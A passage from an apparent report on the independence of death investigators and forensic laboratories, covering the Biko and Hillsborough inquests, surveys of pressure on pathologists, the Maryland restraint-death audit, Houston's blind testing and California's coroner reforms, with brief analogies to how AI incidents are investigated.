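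The NPA reopened the inquest on September 12, 2025, the anniversary of Steve Biko's death, to ask whether anyone had committed an offence. Two former officers it called persons of interest were still alive. The court adjourned until January 2026, partly because both had asked the state to pay for their lawyers, according to the NPA's *Inquest into the Death of Steve Biko Postponed for Case Management* (2025). When hearings began in August 2026, an investigator described missing records and incomplete police files, as Blaauw (2026) reported in *Biko inquest investigator tells of missing records, incomplete dockets*.

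The family said it was not ready and asked Judge Isaac Madondo for a postponement, which he refused. The family then went to another judge, who halted the inquest on September 9 until a court could review Madondo's decision. eNCA's *Biko family welcomes pause in 49-year fight for justice* reported that nobody had opposed the application. The family has waited 49 years and has good reason to want a quick hearing while suspects are alive. But Biko's eldest son, Nkosinathi, told Blaauw that the family was equally worried about a process that was only for show.

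### Hillsborough: edited statements and a cut-off time

On April 15, 1989, a crush at Hillsborough, a football stadium in Sheffield, fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. One of them died in 2021, so the inquests covered 96 deaths. David Duckenfield, who commanded the South Yorkshire Police at the match, had ordered a gate opened to relieve a dangerous crowd outside. Many who entered walked down a tunnel into enclosures that were already full. Duckenfield falsely told football officials that supporters had forced the gate.

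A public inquiry led by Lord Justice Taylor rejected that story within four months and named the failure of police control as the main reason for the disaster. Yet the first inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death in March 1991.

The force's staff and solicitors reviewed officers' written recollections before Taylor's investigators received them. In 2012 the Hillsborough Independent Panel, which the government had appointed to examine the official papers, reported that the force had substantially amended 164 statements, removing or changing comments unfavourable to the police in 116 of them. Some of the changes were of the kind lawyers often make when they tidy a statement, such as removing opinion or hearsay. But an officer's complaint that nobody was in charge is evidence about the command, and investigators cannot follow it up if they never read it.

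The coroner, Stefan Popper, made the other important decision himself, refusing to hear evidence about events after 3.15 pm. He believed, on medical advice, that everyone who died had suffered irreversible injuries by then. The jury therefore could not examine most of the emergency response. The panel's medical review found that as many as 41 of the dead might have had a chance of survival after that time. The cut-off helped the police, even if they had no part in choosing it. Popper also had blood alcohol levels measured for all the dead, including the children, which directed attention towards the supporters' behaviour.

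The review window OpenAI chose for METR, discussed earlier, resembles the cut-off in that a defensible date kept later events out of the investigation. The circumstances were otherwise quite different, since METR told its readers about the limit and OpenAI described some of the later events in its own report.

An outside force, the West Midlands Police, gathered the evidence for Popper. This made the investigation formally more independent than the one in San Joaquin County, where the sheriff's own deputies investigated. But the West Midlands Police still relied on South Yorkshire officers for much of what it knew about the police operation.

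The High Court quashed the first verdicts in December 2012. New inquests ran from March 2014 to April 2016, and the jury decided by seven votes to two that the 96 had been unlawfully killed. It also found that the supporters' behaviour had not contributed to the disaster. A criminal jury nevertheless acquitted Duckenfield of manslaughter in 2019. In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two former officers and the force's former solicitor, who were accused of altering the statements. He ruled that Taylor's inquiry was not a court proceeding, so changing statements written for it could not amount to perverting the course of public justice. Nobody has been convicted over the alterations. Depending on the country, a company might also commit no offence if it edited its engineers' accounts before giving them to an investigator it had invited.

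### How often do pathologists come under pressure?

These cases were exceptional, but surveys suggest that milder pressure is common. The most frequently cited figure comes from the National Association of Medical Examiners. Aiken and Nashelsky state in *Position Paper* that 70 per cent of surveyed members had experienced pressure to influence their findings during their careers. They take the figure from the association's 2013 paper on independence and do not give the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the question.

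Those omissions matter a great deal. If 30 per cent of members replied and 70 per cent of those reported pressure, the true share of the whole membership could be anywhere from 21 per cent, if nobody else had felt any, to 91 per cent, if everybody else had. Pathologists who had fought with a sheriff would probably be more likely to answer than those who had not. "At some point" also covers a whole career, so one angry phone call in thirty years would count, and pathologists who were pressured may not have given in.

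Moriarty (2020) reported on the CBS programme *48 Hours* that 82 per cent of surveyed pathologists had felt pressure to change death certificates. Changing a certificate is narrower than influencing a finding, so this figure should be lower than the 70 per cent reported for influencing findings, but it is higher. The two surveys presumably asked different people or worded the question differently. Part of either figure may reflect pressure from relatives who want a suicide ruled an accident.

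A 2011 survey of the association's members comes closer to measuring interference because it covered what coroners had done, not only whether doctors felt pressure. According to KQED, 43 per cent of those who worked under a coroner said that their coroner had altered a death certificate so that the stated cause contradicted the autopsy. But the survey was voluntary, the doctors had an interest in the argument about who should run death investigations, and a coroner might sometimes have had good reasons for the change.

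A survey can also understate the problem. For *Conflict of Interest in the California Coroner or Sheriff-Coroner Systems*, Huston, Sebetan and Stein (2021) emailed 78 coroners, sheriff-coroners, medical examiners and pathologists, and 35 per cent, or about 27 people, replied. Most worked in counties with a sheriff-coroner. The researchers reported that, based on the replies, the system involved no conflict of interest. The replies are weak evidence that the system is sound, because many came from people who worked within it.

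Together, the surveys make it very unlikely that pressure is confined to a few notorious counties, but they do not show how often it changes a ruling.

### What happens to those who resist?

Pressure is more effective when a pathologist expects to be punished for refusing. *The Independence of Medical Examiners and Forensic Pathologists* (Thomas, Roe and Funk, 2013) describes a dispute in Minnesota over pathologists who gave evidence for the defence. In 2008 a county attorney sent a threatening message to a medical examiner. The state's Supreme Court later ordered a new trial for a woman whose defence the interference had affected. The pressure came from a prosecutor who wanted a witness on his side, and no police officer was under suspicion.

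Employers can do something similar through contracts. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Recognizing the Autonomy and Neutrality of Forensic Pathologists* (2017) reported that many offices forbade or restricted outside work by their pathologists, and that some discouraged them from advising defence lawyers even in other jurisdictions. An office has a fair reason to stop its staff from earning private fees on its own cases, but a wider ban leaves pathologists with only one source of income, which makes any threat to it more serious.

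*Truth, power, and the crisis of forensic independence* (Olson, 2025) collects documented cases in which forensic scientists challenged prosecutors or exposed faults in their institutions and then suffered retaliation, forced resignation or stalled careers. Olson attributes this to a culture that protects its authority by expelling dissenters, and uses René Girard's theory of scapegoating to explain it. The cases show that retaliation happens but not how often, because Olson selected them for that outcome. The scapegoating theory also seems unnecessary, since a manager who dislikes a finding and controls the budget already has a motive and the means to retaliate.

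Omalu and Parson fit Olson's pattern only partly, because both left without Moore having to remove them. Omalu wrote that he left because he feared losing his medical licence for "aiding and abetting" the sheriff.

### How the interference came to light

| Case | Points of control involved | What exposed the problem | Time after the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys, San Joaquin County | Evidence and published finding | A prosecutor faxed the Taser printout to the pathologist | About 2 years |
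| Hampton, Chicago | Choice of investigator and evidence | Outsiders examined the apartment, and a federal grand jury reviewed the ballistics | About 5 months |
| Biko, Port Elizabeth | Evidence | The officers applied for amnesty | 20 years |
| Hillsborough, Sheffield | Evidence and scope | An independent panel gained access to the official papers | 23 years |

Control of the evidence is the only point common to all four cases. It is also the hardest for an honest investigator to overcome. Omalu, a skilled pathologist, at first reached the wrong conclusion about Humphreys because he lacked one printout. The power to pay or dismiss the investigator played no clear part in the rulings in Chicago, South Africa or England, but it may just leave fewer traces, since an investigator who gives way to save a job has no reason to record it.

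The police account in the Chicago case was discredited fastest because people the police did not control could examine the physical evidence. The Hillsborough alterations took longest to become fully public, although Lord Justice Stuart-Smith saw some of them in 1997 and 1998 while reviewing new evidence for the government. He had no ties to the force, but he thought what he saw was minor, and he criticised a few of the changes but advised against a new inquiry.

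Families can ask for a second autopsy, but few in the United States get one. Aiken and Nashelsky report that offices answering a 2021 survey had performed 26,719 autopsies the year before and knew of only four or five second autopsies. A second pathologist also works on a body that the first has already cut open, and usually depends on the first office for photographs, laboratory results and an account of the scene. In the Humphreys case, a second pathologist who didn't have the printout could easily have made the same mistake.

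## Why have appointed experts also reached wrong findings?

Maryland's death investigators work for an appointed statewide medical examiner, and no sheriff there can overrule a pathologist. National statistics have missed a smaller share of police killings in Maryland than in any other state. Yet the Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) concluded in an audit that the medical examiner's office had failed to classify at least 36 deaths after physical restraint as homicides. Appointment and medical training had protected the office from interference by sheriffs but not from other sources of error.

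### How the Maryland audit worked

The audit followed testimony by David Fowler, who had headed the Maryland office until 2019. In 2021 he was a defense witness at the murder trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who had knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Fowler attributed Floyd's death to a sudden disturbance of the heart rhythm and said he would have classed the manner of death as undetermined. The jury convicted Chauvin, and more than 450 medical experts signed a letter asking Maryland to review the deaths in custody that Fowler's office had handled. The attorney general appointed a team of pathologists and psychologists to design the review.

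The team searched a list of 1,313 deaths in custody from 2003 to 2019 for words such as "prone", "Taser" and "agitated", which narrowed it to 142. The office supplied complete files for 136 of these and for three more deaths the team had found in public databases. Two team members, one medical and one from the social sciences, read each file and excluded deaths without an autopsy and deaths clearly unrelated to restraint, such as shootings. That left 87 people who had collapsed or died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint.

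This method could miss a restraint that nobody had written down. The Appeal, a news site, analysed the same list and read more than 50 of the autopsy reports. Before the audit was published, the site doubted that the scope was wide enough.

Thirty-six pathologists completed applications to review the cases. Officials excluded 13 for reasons such as a connection with Fowler or too little experience, and hired 12, seven practising in the United States and five abroad. Three reviewers examined each case, including at least one American and one from another country.

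The team removed names, the dead person's race and the office's conclusions from the files. It also held back the autopsy photographs, which showed skin colour, until a reviewer had recorded an opinion on the cause and manner of death. In this method, which psychologists call sequential unmasking, an expert commits to a judgment before seeing information that might distort it, and can then revise the judgment openly. Reviewers changed their opinion on the manner of death after only 9 of 255 viewings of the photographs. The team could not hide whether police had been involved, because details such as handcuffs revealed it and were medically relevant.

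In 38 cases, all three reviewers independently chose the same manner of death. For each of the other 49, they met by video for half an hour, with officials muted and off camera, and tried to agree. They did so in 36. They did not see what the office had decided until afterward.

| Manner of death | Medical examiner's office | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 48 |
| Accident | 9 | 11 |
| Natural | 7 | 1 |
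| Undetermined | 59 | 14 |
| No agreement | – | 13 |

The reviewers agreed with all 12 of the office's homicide rulings and classed 36 more deaths as homicides. The office had classed 29 of those as undetermined, five as accidents and two as natural. In five further cases, two of the three reviewers favoured homicide. The governor therefore ordered the attorney general to re-examine these 41 deaths.

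Police had restrained 30 of the 36 people who died, and security guards, civilians or others had restrained the other six. But press reports described all 36 as deaths in police custody.

### How firm is the number 36?

The reviewers applied a rule that the National Association of Medical Examiners had published in 2002, before any of these deaths. Under that rule, a death is generally a homicide if it would not have happened but for someone else's deliberate act, even if nobody meant to kill and the person was already ill. The Maryland office often named such an act without calling the death a homicide. Its statements of cause mentioned restraint, or something close to it, in 47 of the 87 cases, so it must have classified at least 35 of those deaths as something else. One reviewer objected that an examiner should call a death undetermined only if the facts are unknown, and "not when you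 cannot make up your mind".

But the same guide says only that restraint deaths "may be" homicides, and that there is often no right answer when experts differ. One reviewer chose homicide in 31 per cent of their cases and another in 82 per cent. In 75 of the 87 files, at least one reviewer found too little information about how long the restraint had lasted, and only two files contained video. A cautious pathologist could honestly decline to choose in such a case.

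That seems to have been Fowler's view, though he has not answered the audit in public and did not respond to The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, or the Associated Press. His former assistant Bruce Goldfarb told the Banner that Fowler did not deserve the backlash. In a memoir, Goldfarb recalls that Fowler thought cautious rulings more "intellectually honest" when several factors had contributed to a death, and never argued with his examiners about their conclusions.

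Some evidence supports this account. The earlier state comparison showed that Fowler's office also left the manner of death open in most drug deaths, so the habit was not confined to cases involving police. The office also ruled Freddie Gray's death in 2015 a homicide because officers had repeatedly failed to get him medical help, as Witte and Skene (2025) recall in *Dozens of deaths in police custody were misclassified in autopsies*. Prosecutors charged six officers over Gray's death but convicted none. An office determined to shield the police would be unlikely to make that homicide ruling.

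General caution does not fully explain the office's findings. Reviewers considered 48 of the deaths homicides. The office had agreed in 7 of the 13 cases where someone other than police applied the restraint, but in only 5 of the 35 where police did. It had agreed in 7 of 16 cases when the dead person was White and 5 of 32 when the person was Black. The comparison by race is more persuasive because the reviewers did not know anyone's race when they first decided. They did know whether police had applied the restraint, so their own suspicion of officers could explain some of the difference between police and other cases. The numbers are small, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as drug use. Attorney General Anthony Brown said the report did not suggest intentional misconduct by any examiner, according to The Baltimore Banner.

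The audit also had weaknesses as an independent investigation. Jeff Kukucka, the psychologist who ran it, had already co-written a disputed study of bias among medical examiners. Many American pathologists declined to take part, and Dwayne Wolf, a deputy coroner in Ohio, said most of them could have predicted the result. Those who applied may have been more willing than their colleagues to find fault. Still, the foreign reviewers chose homicide about as often as the Americans did (63 and 55 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance), which makes it less likely that American politics alone explains the result.

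A different panel would probably not have reached exactly 36. The best-supported figure is 21, the number of these deaths that all three reviewers classed as homicides before they spoke to one another. That is still nearly twice the number of homicides the office found among all 87 deaths.

Maryland's medical examiner's office has so far changed none of its 41 disputed rulings, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review* (2026). That document concerns Mary Croker, who died in 2010 after a struggle in which witnesses said she tried to stab an officer with a pen. Prosecutors found too little evidence to reopen her case, and in September 2026 they reached the same conclusion about James Adell, who died in 2013. Neither decision shows that the reviewers were wrong, because a death can be a homicide without being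 a crime.

### A diagnosis that suited the police

In 42 of the 87 cases, the Maryland office had attributed the death at least partly to "excited delirium", "agitated delirium" or something similar. The term describes a person who is extremely agitated and confused, often aggressive, unusually strong and insensitive to pain, and who may die suddenly. The Florida medical examiner Charles Wetli and a colleague introduced it in 1985 to explain the deaths of seven cocaine users whom police had restrained.

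The theory of excited delirium favoured the police because it attributed a death to the person's own condition rather than to restraint by the officers. An autopsy cannot confirm the diagnosis, which rests mainly on how the person behaved, and in a custody death the officers are often the main witnesses to that behaviour. A pathologist who accepted the theory could therefore clear the officers based on their own account, without feeling any pressure or intending to help them.

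Fowler and his colleagues borrowed the idea of excited delirium and endorsed it in two papers in the late 2000s. One paper described 45 deaths in police custody. The office had attributed 24 of them to excited or agitated delirium and classed only six of the 45 as homicides. Of the 42 delirium cases in the audit, the office had called 39 undetermined and one a homicide. The reviewers, who did not know the office had diagnosed delirium, called 25 of the 42 homicides.

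Medical opinion turned against the term over several years. A 2020 review of published cases found that the risk of death rose with the severity of the restraint, as one would expect if restraint caused the deaths. The American Psychiatric Association rejected the diagnosis that year, and the American Medical Association did so in 2021. In 2023 the National Association of Medical Examiners and the American College of Emergency Physicians, whose members had used it most, said they did not support it as a cause of death. State officials told the Banner that the Maryland office had dropped the term in 2020. But in 2022 the office's acting chief told the audit team that it had no official policy and that each examiner could decide whether to use the term.

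It would be unfair to judge a 2006 ruling wholly by the medicine of 2023, as several reviewers said. The theory was respectable among forensic pathologists for decades, so its influence was harder to notice than a threat from a sheriff. A colleague asked for a second opinion would probably have agreed with the first if they had learned the same theory.

Investigators of AI incidents could make a similar mistake. If they share developers' habit of attributing failures to a model's "misaligned" character, they may give too little attention to the people who set its task and left it running, as Nguyen and colleagues argued about OpenAI. Unlike excited delirium, misalignment can be a real cause, so investigators cannot simply ban the word. But it can be a convenient explanation for a company, just as excited delirium was for those it protected, and outside experts trained in the same laboratories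 as the developers might not notice.

### The child, the boyfriend and the grandmother

Background information can also influence an expert who has no theory to defend. Fingerprint examiners have sometimes changed their conclusions about the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Neither affects whether two prints match, so these changes were errors.

Itiel Dror, a specialist in cognitive bias, and colleagues including Kukucka looked for the same effect in death investigation. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions* (2021), they gave 133 forensic pathologists an invented case of a young child who had died of head injuries. The medical findings were identical for everyone, but some participants read that the child was Black and had been in the care of the mother's boyfriend, while others read that the child was White and had been with a grandmother.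 More than half of the participants called the manner of death "undetermined". Among the rest, those who read about the Black child and the boyfriend were much more likely to choose homicide over accident than those who read the other version.

The researchers also examined ten years of Nevada death certificates for children under six and found that pathologists ruled homicide rather than accident more often for Black children than for White children. This is weaker evidence, because the true homicide rates may have differed between the two groups.

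Nearly 90 forensic professionals signed a rebuttal that said the paper contained "egregious" errors, demanded that the journal retract it and called the charge of racial bias "absurd". Their tone was excessive, but they had a serious argument. Manner of death depends on circumstances, and a young child is at greater risk from an unrelated man in the household than from a grandmother. Who was looking after the child is therefore real evidence that a pathologist should consider. The experiment also changed the child's race and the carer together, so it cannot show which one affected the answers.

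Dror and his colleagues replied that the carer's identity has no bearing on what the injuries show. Even if it is statistically informative, there is good reason to keep it out of the medical finding. A jury will hear who was with the child anyway, and if that fact has already shaped the pathologist's ruling, the jury will count it twice, as if it were two separate pieces of evidence. The experiment shows that non-medical facts can change a ruling, but not that race alone does so. It also does not show which group of pathologists was wrong, because the invented case had no correct answer.

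The dispute also showed how a profession treats dissenters. Jonathan Arden, a former chief medical examiner of Washington, D.C., who worked on the study, told the Banner that he resigned from the National Association of Medical Examiners over the issue after 35 years as a member. The pathologists who reviewed the Maryland cases would not let the state publish their names because they feared a backlash from colleagues.

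### Charles Smith: an expert whom nobody checked

In Ontario, every coroner is a doctor appointed by the government, and coroners send bodies to pathologists for autopsy. From 1992, Charles Smith was the most important of these pathologists in children's cases, directing a special unit at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. He was an experienced children's pathologist but had no formal forensic training. He later testified that when he began appearing in court, he thought his job was to support the prosecution.

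Smith's superiors had an early warning in 1991, when a judge acquitted a girl who had been twelve when a baby in her care died, and criticised Smith's evidence against her in detail. They took no effective action and put him in charge of the new unit the following year. Outside experts later re-examined 45 of his cases and disputed his opinion in 20, including 12 in which courts had found somebody guilty. William Mullins-Johnson had spent twelve years in prison after being convicted of murdering his four-year-old niece, although there was no reliable evidence that anyone had killed her.

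The Goudge Inquiry (2008), a public inquiry led by the judge Stephen Goudge, blamed Smith's supervisors as well as Smith. The chief coroner, James Young, and his deputy, James Cairns, were doctors but not pathologists, so they could not easily judge his work. They also relied heavily on him because few others would take such cases. Goudge found that they had actively protected him as complaints accumulated. Smith remained director of the unit until 2004.

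Smith's errors mostly helped prosecutors, but police did not need to pressure him. He was a hospital employee, and his secure post and high reputation let him keep making them.

### Steven Hayne: paid by the body

Steven Hayne's position in Mississippi was nearly the reverse. He was a private pathologist whom the state's elected coroners, often in consultation with prosecutors, chose case by case and paid per autopsy. He did most of the state's autopsies from the late 1980s until 2008. According to Radley Balko and Tucker Carrington's *The Cadaver King and the Country Dentist* (2018), he performed well over a thousand in a typical year. The National Association of Medical Examiners sets a ceiling of 325 a year for one pathologist.

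Hayne performed the autopsies on two three-year-old girls murdered in the same rural county in 1990 and 1992, and thought he saw human bite marks. He called in a dentist, Michael West, who matched the marks to Levon Brooks in one case and Kennedy Brewer in the other. Juries convicted both men, and a court sentenced Brewer to death. DNA evidence later led investigators to another man, who confessed to both murders, and courts cleared Brooks and Brewer in 2008. Other experts thought insects and decay had probably caused the marks.

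Hayne denied shaping his findings to please anyone. He sued the Innocence Project for defamation after it campaigned against him, and it paid him $100,000 to settle. Even if he was honest, his income depended on coroners who could send the next body elsewhere if they disliked a finding. The state post whose holder might have supervised him was vacant from 1995 until after Mississippi stopped using him.

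### Which causes can independence reach?

Independence addresses outside pressure better than it addresses the other causes of wrong findings. If Hayne had received a salary, taken cases in rotation and answered to someone other than the coroners and prosecutors who used his findings, he would have had much less reason to please them. The same protections would help with the demands and threats that pathologists describe in surveys. An AI company that chooses and pays an assessor separately for each incident would give that assessor the same incentives Hayne had, even if it never asked for a particular result.

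Habitual loyalty is harder to correct. Maryland's examiners did not work for the police, but they had absorbed a theory and a convention that favoured the police. Smith identified with prosecutors although he worked for a hospital. Moving an expert to a separate employer may weaken such loyalties over time by reducing daily contact, but it does not change what the expert learned in training. Reviewers from other countries or disciplines can help if they do not share the expert's assumptions.

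Whether independence protects an examiner from biased information depends on what it includes. An examiner with a secure job still cannot tell how long officers held a man down if the only account comes from the officers. She needs the power to obtain video and question witnesses herself. She may also need to start with the medical facts alone, an approach the National Academies favour, according to Neufeld and Cohn (2025) in *Justice Requires Excluding Manner Of Death As Evidence*. The Maryland reviewers largely did not work this way, since their files included the police account from the beginning. Neufeld and Cohn, who work for the Innocence Project, would also keep manner of death out of criminal trials, partly because pathologists have no special skill in judging whether a police report or a confession is true.

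Independence does not fix weak supervision and can make it worse, because nobody corrects an expert whom nobody can overrule. Internal checks are a limited remedy, since a colleague who follows the same convention will tend to approve the result. Maryland's office already required a second review of deaths it classed as homicide or undetermined before the audit, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services. Fowler himself had put his name to a 2017 paper that recommended continual sampling of in-custody deaths to "minimize bias". Maryland announced its audit four years later, after he had retired.

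## Which reforms made forensic investigators more independent?

Reforms have made forensic investigators more independent mainly by taking powers away from the police, such as the power to employ the analyst, attend the autopsy or sign the death certificate. Houston moved its crime laboratory out of the police department in 2014, and San Joaquin County later took death investigation away from its sheriff. It is much less clear whether the reforms made findings more accurate. Fernandez compared states before and after they replaced their coroners, but no before-and-after evaluation exists for Houston, San Joaquin or most of the other reforms described here.

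### The 2009 plan

The National Research Council's 2009 report *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* recommended removing every public forensic laboratory from the administrative control of police and prosecutors, and replacing coroners with medical examiners. Both changes would have been voluntary. Congress was supposed to pay states and cities to make them, through a new National Institute of Forensic Science.

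Congress never created the institute, so the incentive money never came, and most public laboratories stayed inside law enforcement agencies. In 2025, the National Academies found that the death investigation system was still fragmented, with too little money and too few accredited offices and forensic pathologists. They credited professional associations and federal agencies with some progress.

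Many pathologists agreed with the aim. Baker (2016), in *Forensic Pathology as a Forensic Science*, argued that the best way to ensure good work and minimise bias was to guarantee medical examiners' independence through legislation or court rulings. Baker was a medical examiner in Minneapolis and later performed the autopsy on George Floyd. The Maryland audit suggests he overestimated how much independence reduces bias, but a legal guarantee at least stays in force when a new sheriff or mayor takes office.

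### Houston's laboratory leaves the police

Houston went further than most cities after its police laboratory became notorious for unreliable work. In 2012 it formed a local government corporation, a type of company that Texas cities can set up to carry out public functions. The new Houston Forensic Science Center took over the laboratory from the police in April 2014, according to *The Recovery of Houston* by Peter Stout, the center's president.

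Houston's mayor appoints the nine directors of the Houston Forensic Science Center and the city council confirms them, according to a press release from the center (2016). The directors meet in public. They appoint the president and other officers each year, so a police chief who dislikes a result cannot dismiss the person responsible for it. The center is less independent of the city, because the mayor chooses the directors and the city provides most of the money. The police are still its main customer.

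The center's best-known reform is its programme of blind tests. In an ordinary proficiency test, analysts know that someone is testing them and may take more care than usual. A national study in 1977 found that laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as real evidence than on declared tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how Houston disguises its own:

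1. Staff in the quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, study real cases to learn what officers send, how they package it and how they word their requests.
2. They invent a case. A website generates the suspect's name and date of birth, an online map provides an address, and the police records system issues an incident number.
3. They prepare evidence to which they know the answer. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a measured alcohol level and remove the supplier's label. For a drugs case, they may use seized drugs that the police were about to destroy.
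4. They take the evidence to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other item. If the analysis needs a request, they submit one in the name of an officer who has agreed to this. They also warn the officer, who might otherwise give the test away if an analyst called with a question.
5. The analyst works on the case and reports a result, which the quality division compares with the expected answer.

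From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the quality division submitted 973 test cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. Clues included handwriting on some submission forms that was too neat for a police officer, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would have put their hands. Quality staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. The center gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and fined them a dollar for a wrong guess.

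Hundl and colleagues, most of whom worked at the center, counted all 901 results as satisfactory. But an analyst could pass without being fully accurate, for example by using the right technique on an object and finding no fingerprints. The tests were probably more useful for revealing weak procedures. One analyst captured only part of a phone's text messages, and in another case two people overlooked a request for fingerprinting. The center changed its procedures after both.

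The firearms results are more revealing. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, reported on 51 cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never matched a bullet or cartridge case to the wrong gun, and never ruled out the right one. But they often declined to decide:

| What the test's designers knew | Comparisons | Examiners called it inconclusive |
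|---|---|---|
| Both items came from the same gun | 386 | 119 (31%) |
| The items came from different guns | 143 | 106 (74%) |

These figures imply that examiners gave no definite answer in 43 per cent of the comparisons where one existed. The paper's figure of 40.3 per cent is lower because its total includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison. The center deliberately submitted difficult evidence, including bullets from similar guns, and the profession's rules allow an inconclusive result. Still, a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet gains much less from an "inconclusive" result than from having the gun ruled out. A laboratory would be unlikely to notice this pattern in ordinary cases, where nobody knows the right answer.

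The programme continues on a smaller scale. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) records 29 blind tests and checks submitted in March 2026 and 28 in April, compared with monthly targets across all sections that totalled 71 in 2018. Each target was 5 per cent of the section's caseload, so the decline may partly reflect fewer cases. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, because supplies are cheap outside toxicology, though Hundl and colleagues estimated that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

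Blind testing also depends on the police, who provide the incident numbers, the property room and much of the evidence. If they stopped cooperating, the Houston laboratory would lose its best check on its own work. Its independence therefore depends partly on good relations with the agency it separated from.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) calls the center an exemplar, but that article introduces a collection that opens with an essay by Stout. The center has also had serious problems. KPRC 2's *Nearly 400 cases in Houston flagged due to forensic failures* (2024) reported that prosecutors had issued 392 notices telling defendants about information that might help them, in connection with an analyst the center had dismissed. Nobody ran comparable blind tests in the old police laboratory, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of leaving the police.

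### Washington: an independent laboratory loses its accreditation

Washington, D.C., also took its forensic laboratory away from the police, opening a separate Department of Forensic Sciences in 2012. In 2015 accreditors made the department stop DNA testing after prosecutors complained about how it interpreted samples containing several people's DNA. In 2021 it lost its accreditation altogether.

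The 2021 dispute concerned cartridge cases from two murders. The laboratory's examiners said one gun had fired them all, and experts hired by prosecutors disagreed. The accrediting body then found credible evidence that the laboratory had concealed information from its assessors. The director resigned, and the city had to send evidence elsewhere. The laboratory took more than two years to regain accreditation for any of its forensic work.

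Protecting the laboratory's reputation gave the managers in Washington a reason to hide a mistake, even without pressure from a police chief. Prosecutors helped to expose the problem, which is awkward for supporters of independence because the 2009 plan was meant to free laboratories from prosecutors as well as police. But prosecutors could raise the alarm without controlling the laboratory. They needed access to the evidence, their own experts and an accreditor willing to act.

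### California's narrower laws

California has mostly left sheriff-coroners in place and limited what they can do. The California Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 1379* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, reports that 48 of the state's 58 counties combine the offices of sheriff and coroner, seven have an independent medical examiner, and three have a separate coroner.

| Measure | Main requirement | Outcome |
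|---|---|---|
| SB 1189 (2016) | Doctors perform all forensic autopsies, and officers involved in a death stay out | In force since January 2017 |
| SB 1303 (2018) | Counties of more than 500,000 people without their own charter appoint a medical examiner | Vetoed |
| AB 1608 (2022) | Counties separate the two offices unless their charter combines them | Failed in the state Senate |
| AB 1108 (2025) | Outsiders rule on deaths in custody where the sheriff is also the coroner | Starts January 1, 2027 |
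| SB 1379 (2026) | Riverside County separates the offices | Deadline of July 1, 2027 |

The 2016 law's "in consultation with" rule was weak and left Sheriff Moore the final word on the manner of death, but two of its other rules were more useful. The law barred officers directly involved in a death from the autopsy room and from any part of the examination. It also required law enforcement to give the pathologist any related reports, videos and laboratory tests before the investigation ended. A similar rule in 2008 might have got Omalu the Taser printout in time. But the ban does not cover the officers' colleagues if they are investigating the death, and the section sets no penalty for withholding evidence. Omalu and Parson both resigned during the law's first year.

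Their resignations achieved more in San Joaquin County than the law had. On April 24, 2018, the county's supervisors voted to create an independent medical examiner's office, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1108* (2025). The change took the power to certify the manner of death away from the sheriff. Under state law, the supervisors appoint the medical examiner, who must be a pathologist. Nobody has published a comparison of the county's rulings before and after the change, so its effect on them is unknown.

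Attempts to extend the change to other counties failed in 2018 and 2022. Sheriffs and many county officials argued that a combined office is cheaper. The California Senate's *AB1608 Senate Floor Analyses* (2022) raised the better objection that state law set no specific qualifications for coroners. A county could have obeyed the bill by replacing its sheriff-coroner with a separate coroner who knew no more about medicine than the sheriff did.

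In 2023 California banned "excited delirium" as a diagnosis or cause of death. The state also has an official who reviews deaths in local jails and recommends changes. Sheriffs have 90 days to say which recommendations they will carry out, so they can apparently decline the rest.

### What changes in California on January 1, 2027?

AB 1108 bars sheriff-coroners from ruling on the deaths in which their conflict of interest is greatest. From January 1, 2027, a sheriff-coroner may not determine the circumstances, manner or cause of any death in custody, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1108* (2025). This includes deaths during an arrest and, where the sheriff-coroner has jurisdiction, deaths in federal immigration detention. The county must instead use an independent coroner or medical examiner from another county, or a private provider whose doctors specialise in pathology.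 The death certificate has to match the outsider's findings, so under this rule Moore could not have recorded "accident" when Omalu had found "homicide". The findings also go directly to the family.

The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1108* (2025) found that under an earlier version of the bill, a coroner from another county might not be a doctor, and no doctor would have a say in the ruling if nobody performed an autopsy. The Justice2Jobs Coalition, which opposed the bill, doubted that the few counties with medical examiners could take on more work. It also expected sheriffs to keep hiring the private pathologists who already depended on them for all their income.

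The final text partly answers the last objection. The county's board of supervisors, not the sheriff, chooses the examiners, and a private provider that handles a county's custody deaths cannot take that county's other cases during the contract. But the board must choose again every year, and the county may have to pay damages if an examiner rules that jailers killed someone. A private pathologist who wants another contract would therefore have a milder version of Steven Hayne's problem. A salaried medical examiner from another county would have much less at stake.

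The law also does not specify who collects evidence at the jail, so sheriff's deputies could still take the photographs and interview the other prisoners. The outside pathologist would then rely on what the deputies provided. Nobody will be able to judge any of this until the law has been in force for some time.

After residents demanded a coroner separate from the sheriff, Riverside County's supervisors voted in March 2024 to keep the offices together and contract with neighbouring counties for some autopsies. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1379, which requires the county to separate the offices (Ramirez, *Newsom Signs Bill Calling For Riverside Sheriff, Coroner To Be Separated*, 2026). The county must abolish its coroner's office and create a medical examiner's office (KVCR News, *Riverside County Sheriff and Coroner poised for a split*, 2026).

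The county's chief executive told Ramirez that the law did not cover substantial costs. Legislative staff had estimated that an earlier version might cost more than $1 million a year. For comparison, Riverside has paid more than $13.3 million to settle lawsuits over deaths in its jails, according to newspaper reports cited by the Assembly committee. But a medical examiner would not directly prevent those deaths, and honest rulings might lead to more lawsuits at first.

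### Supervising coroners in Ontario and England

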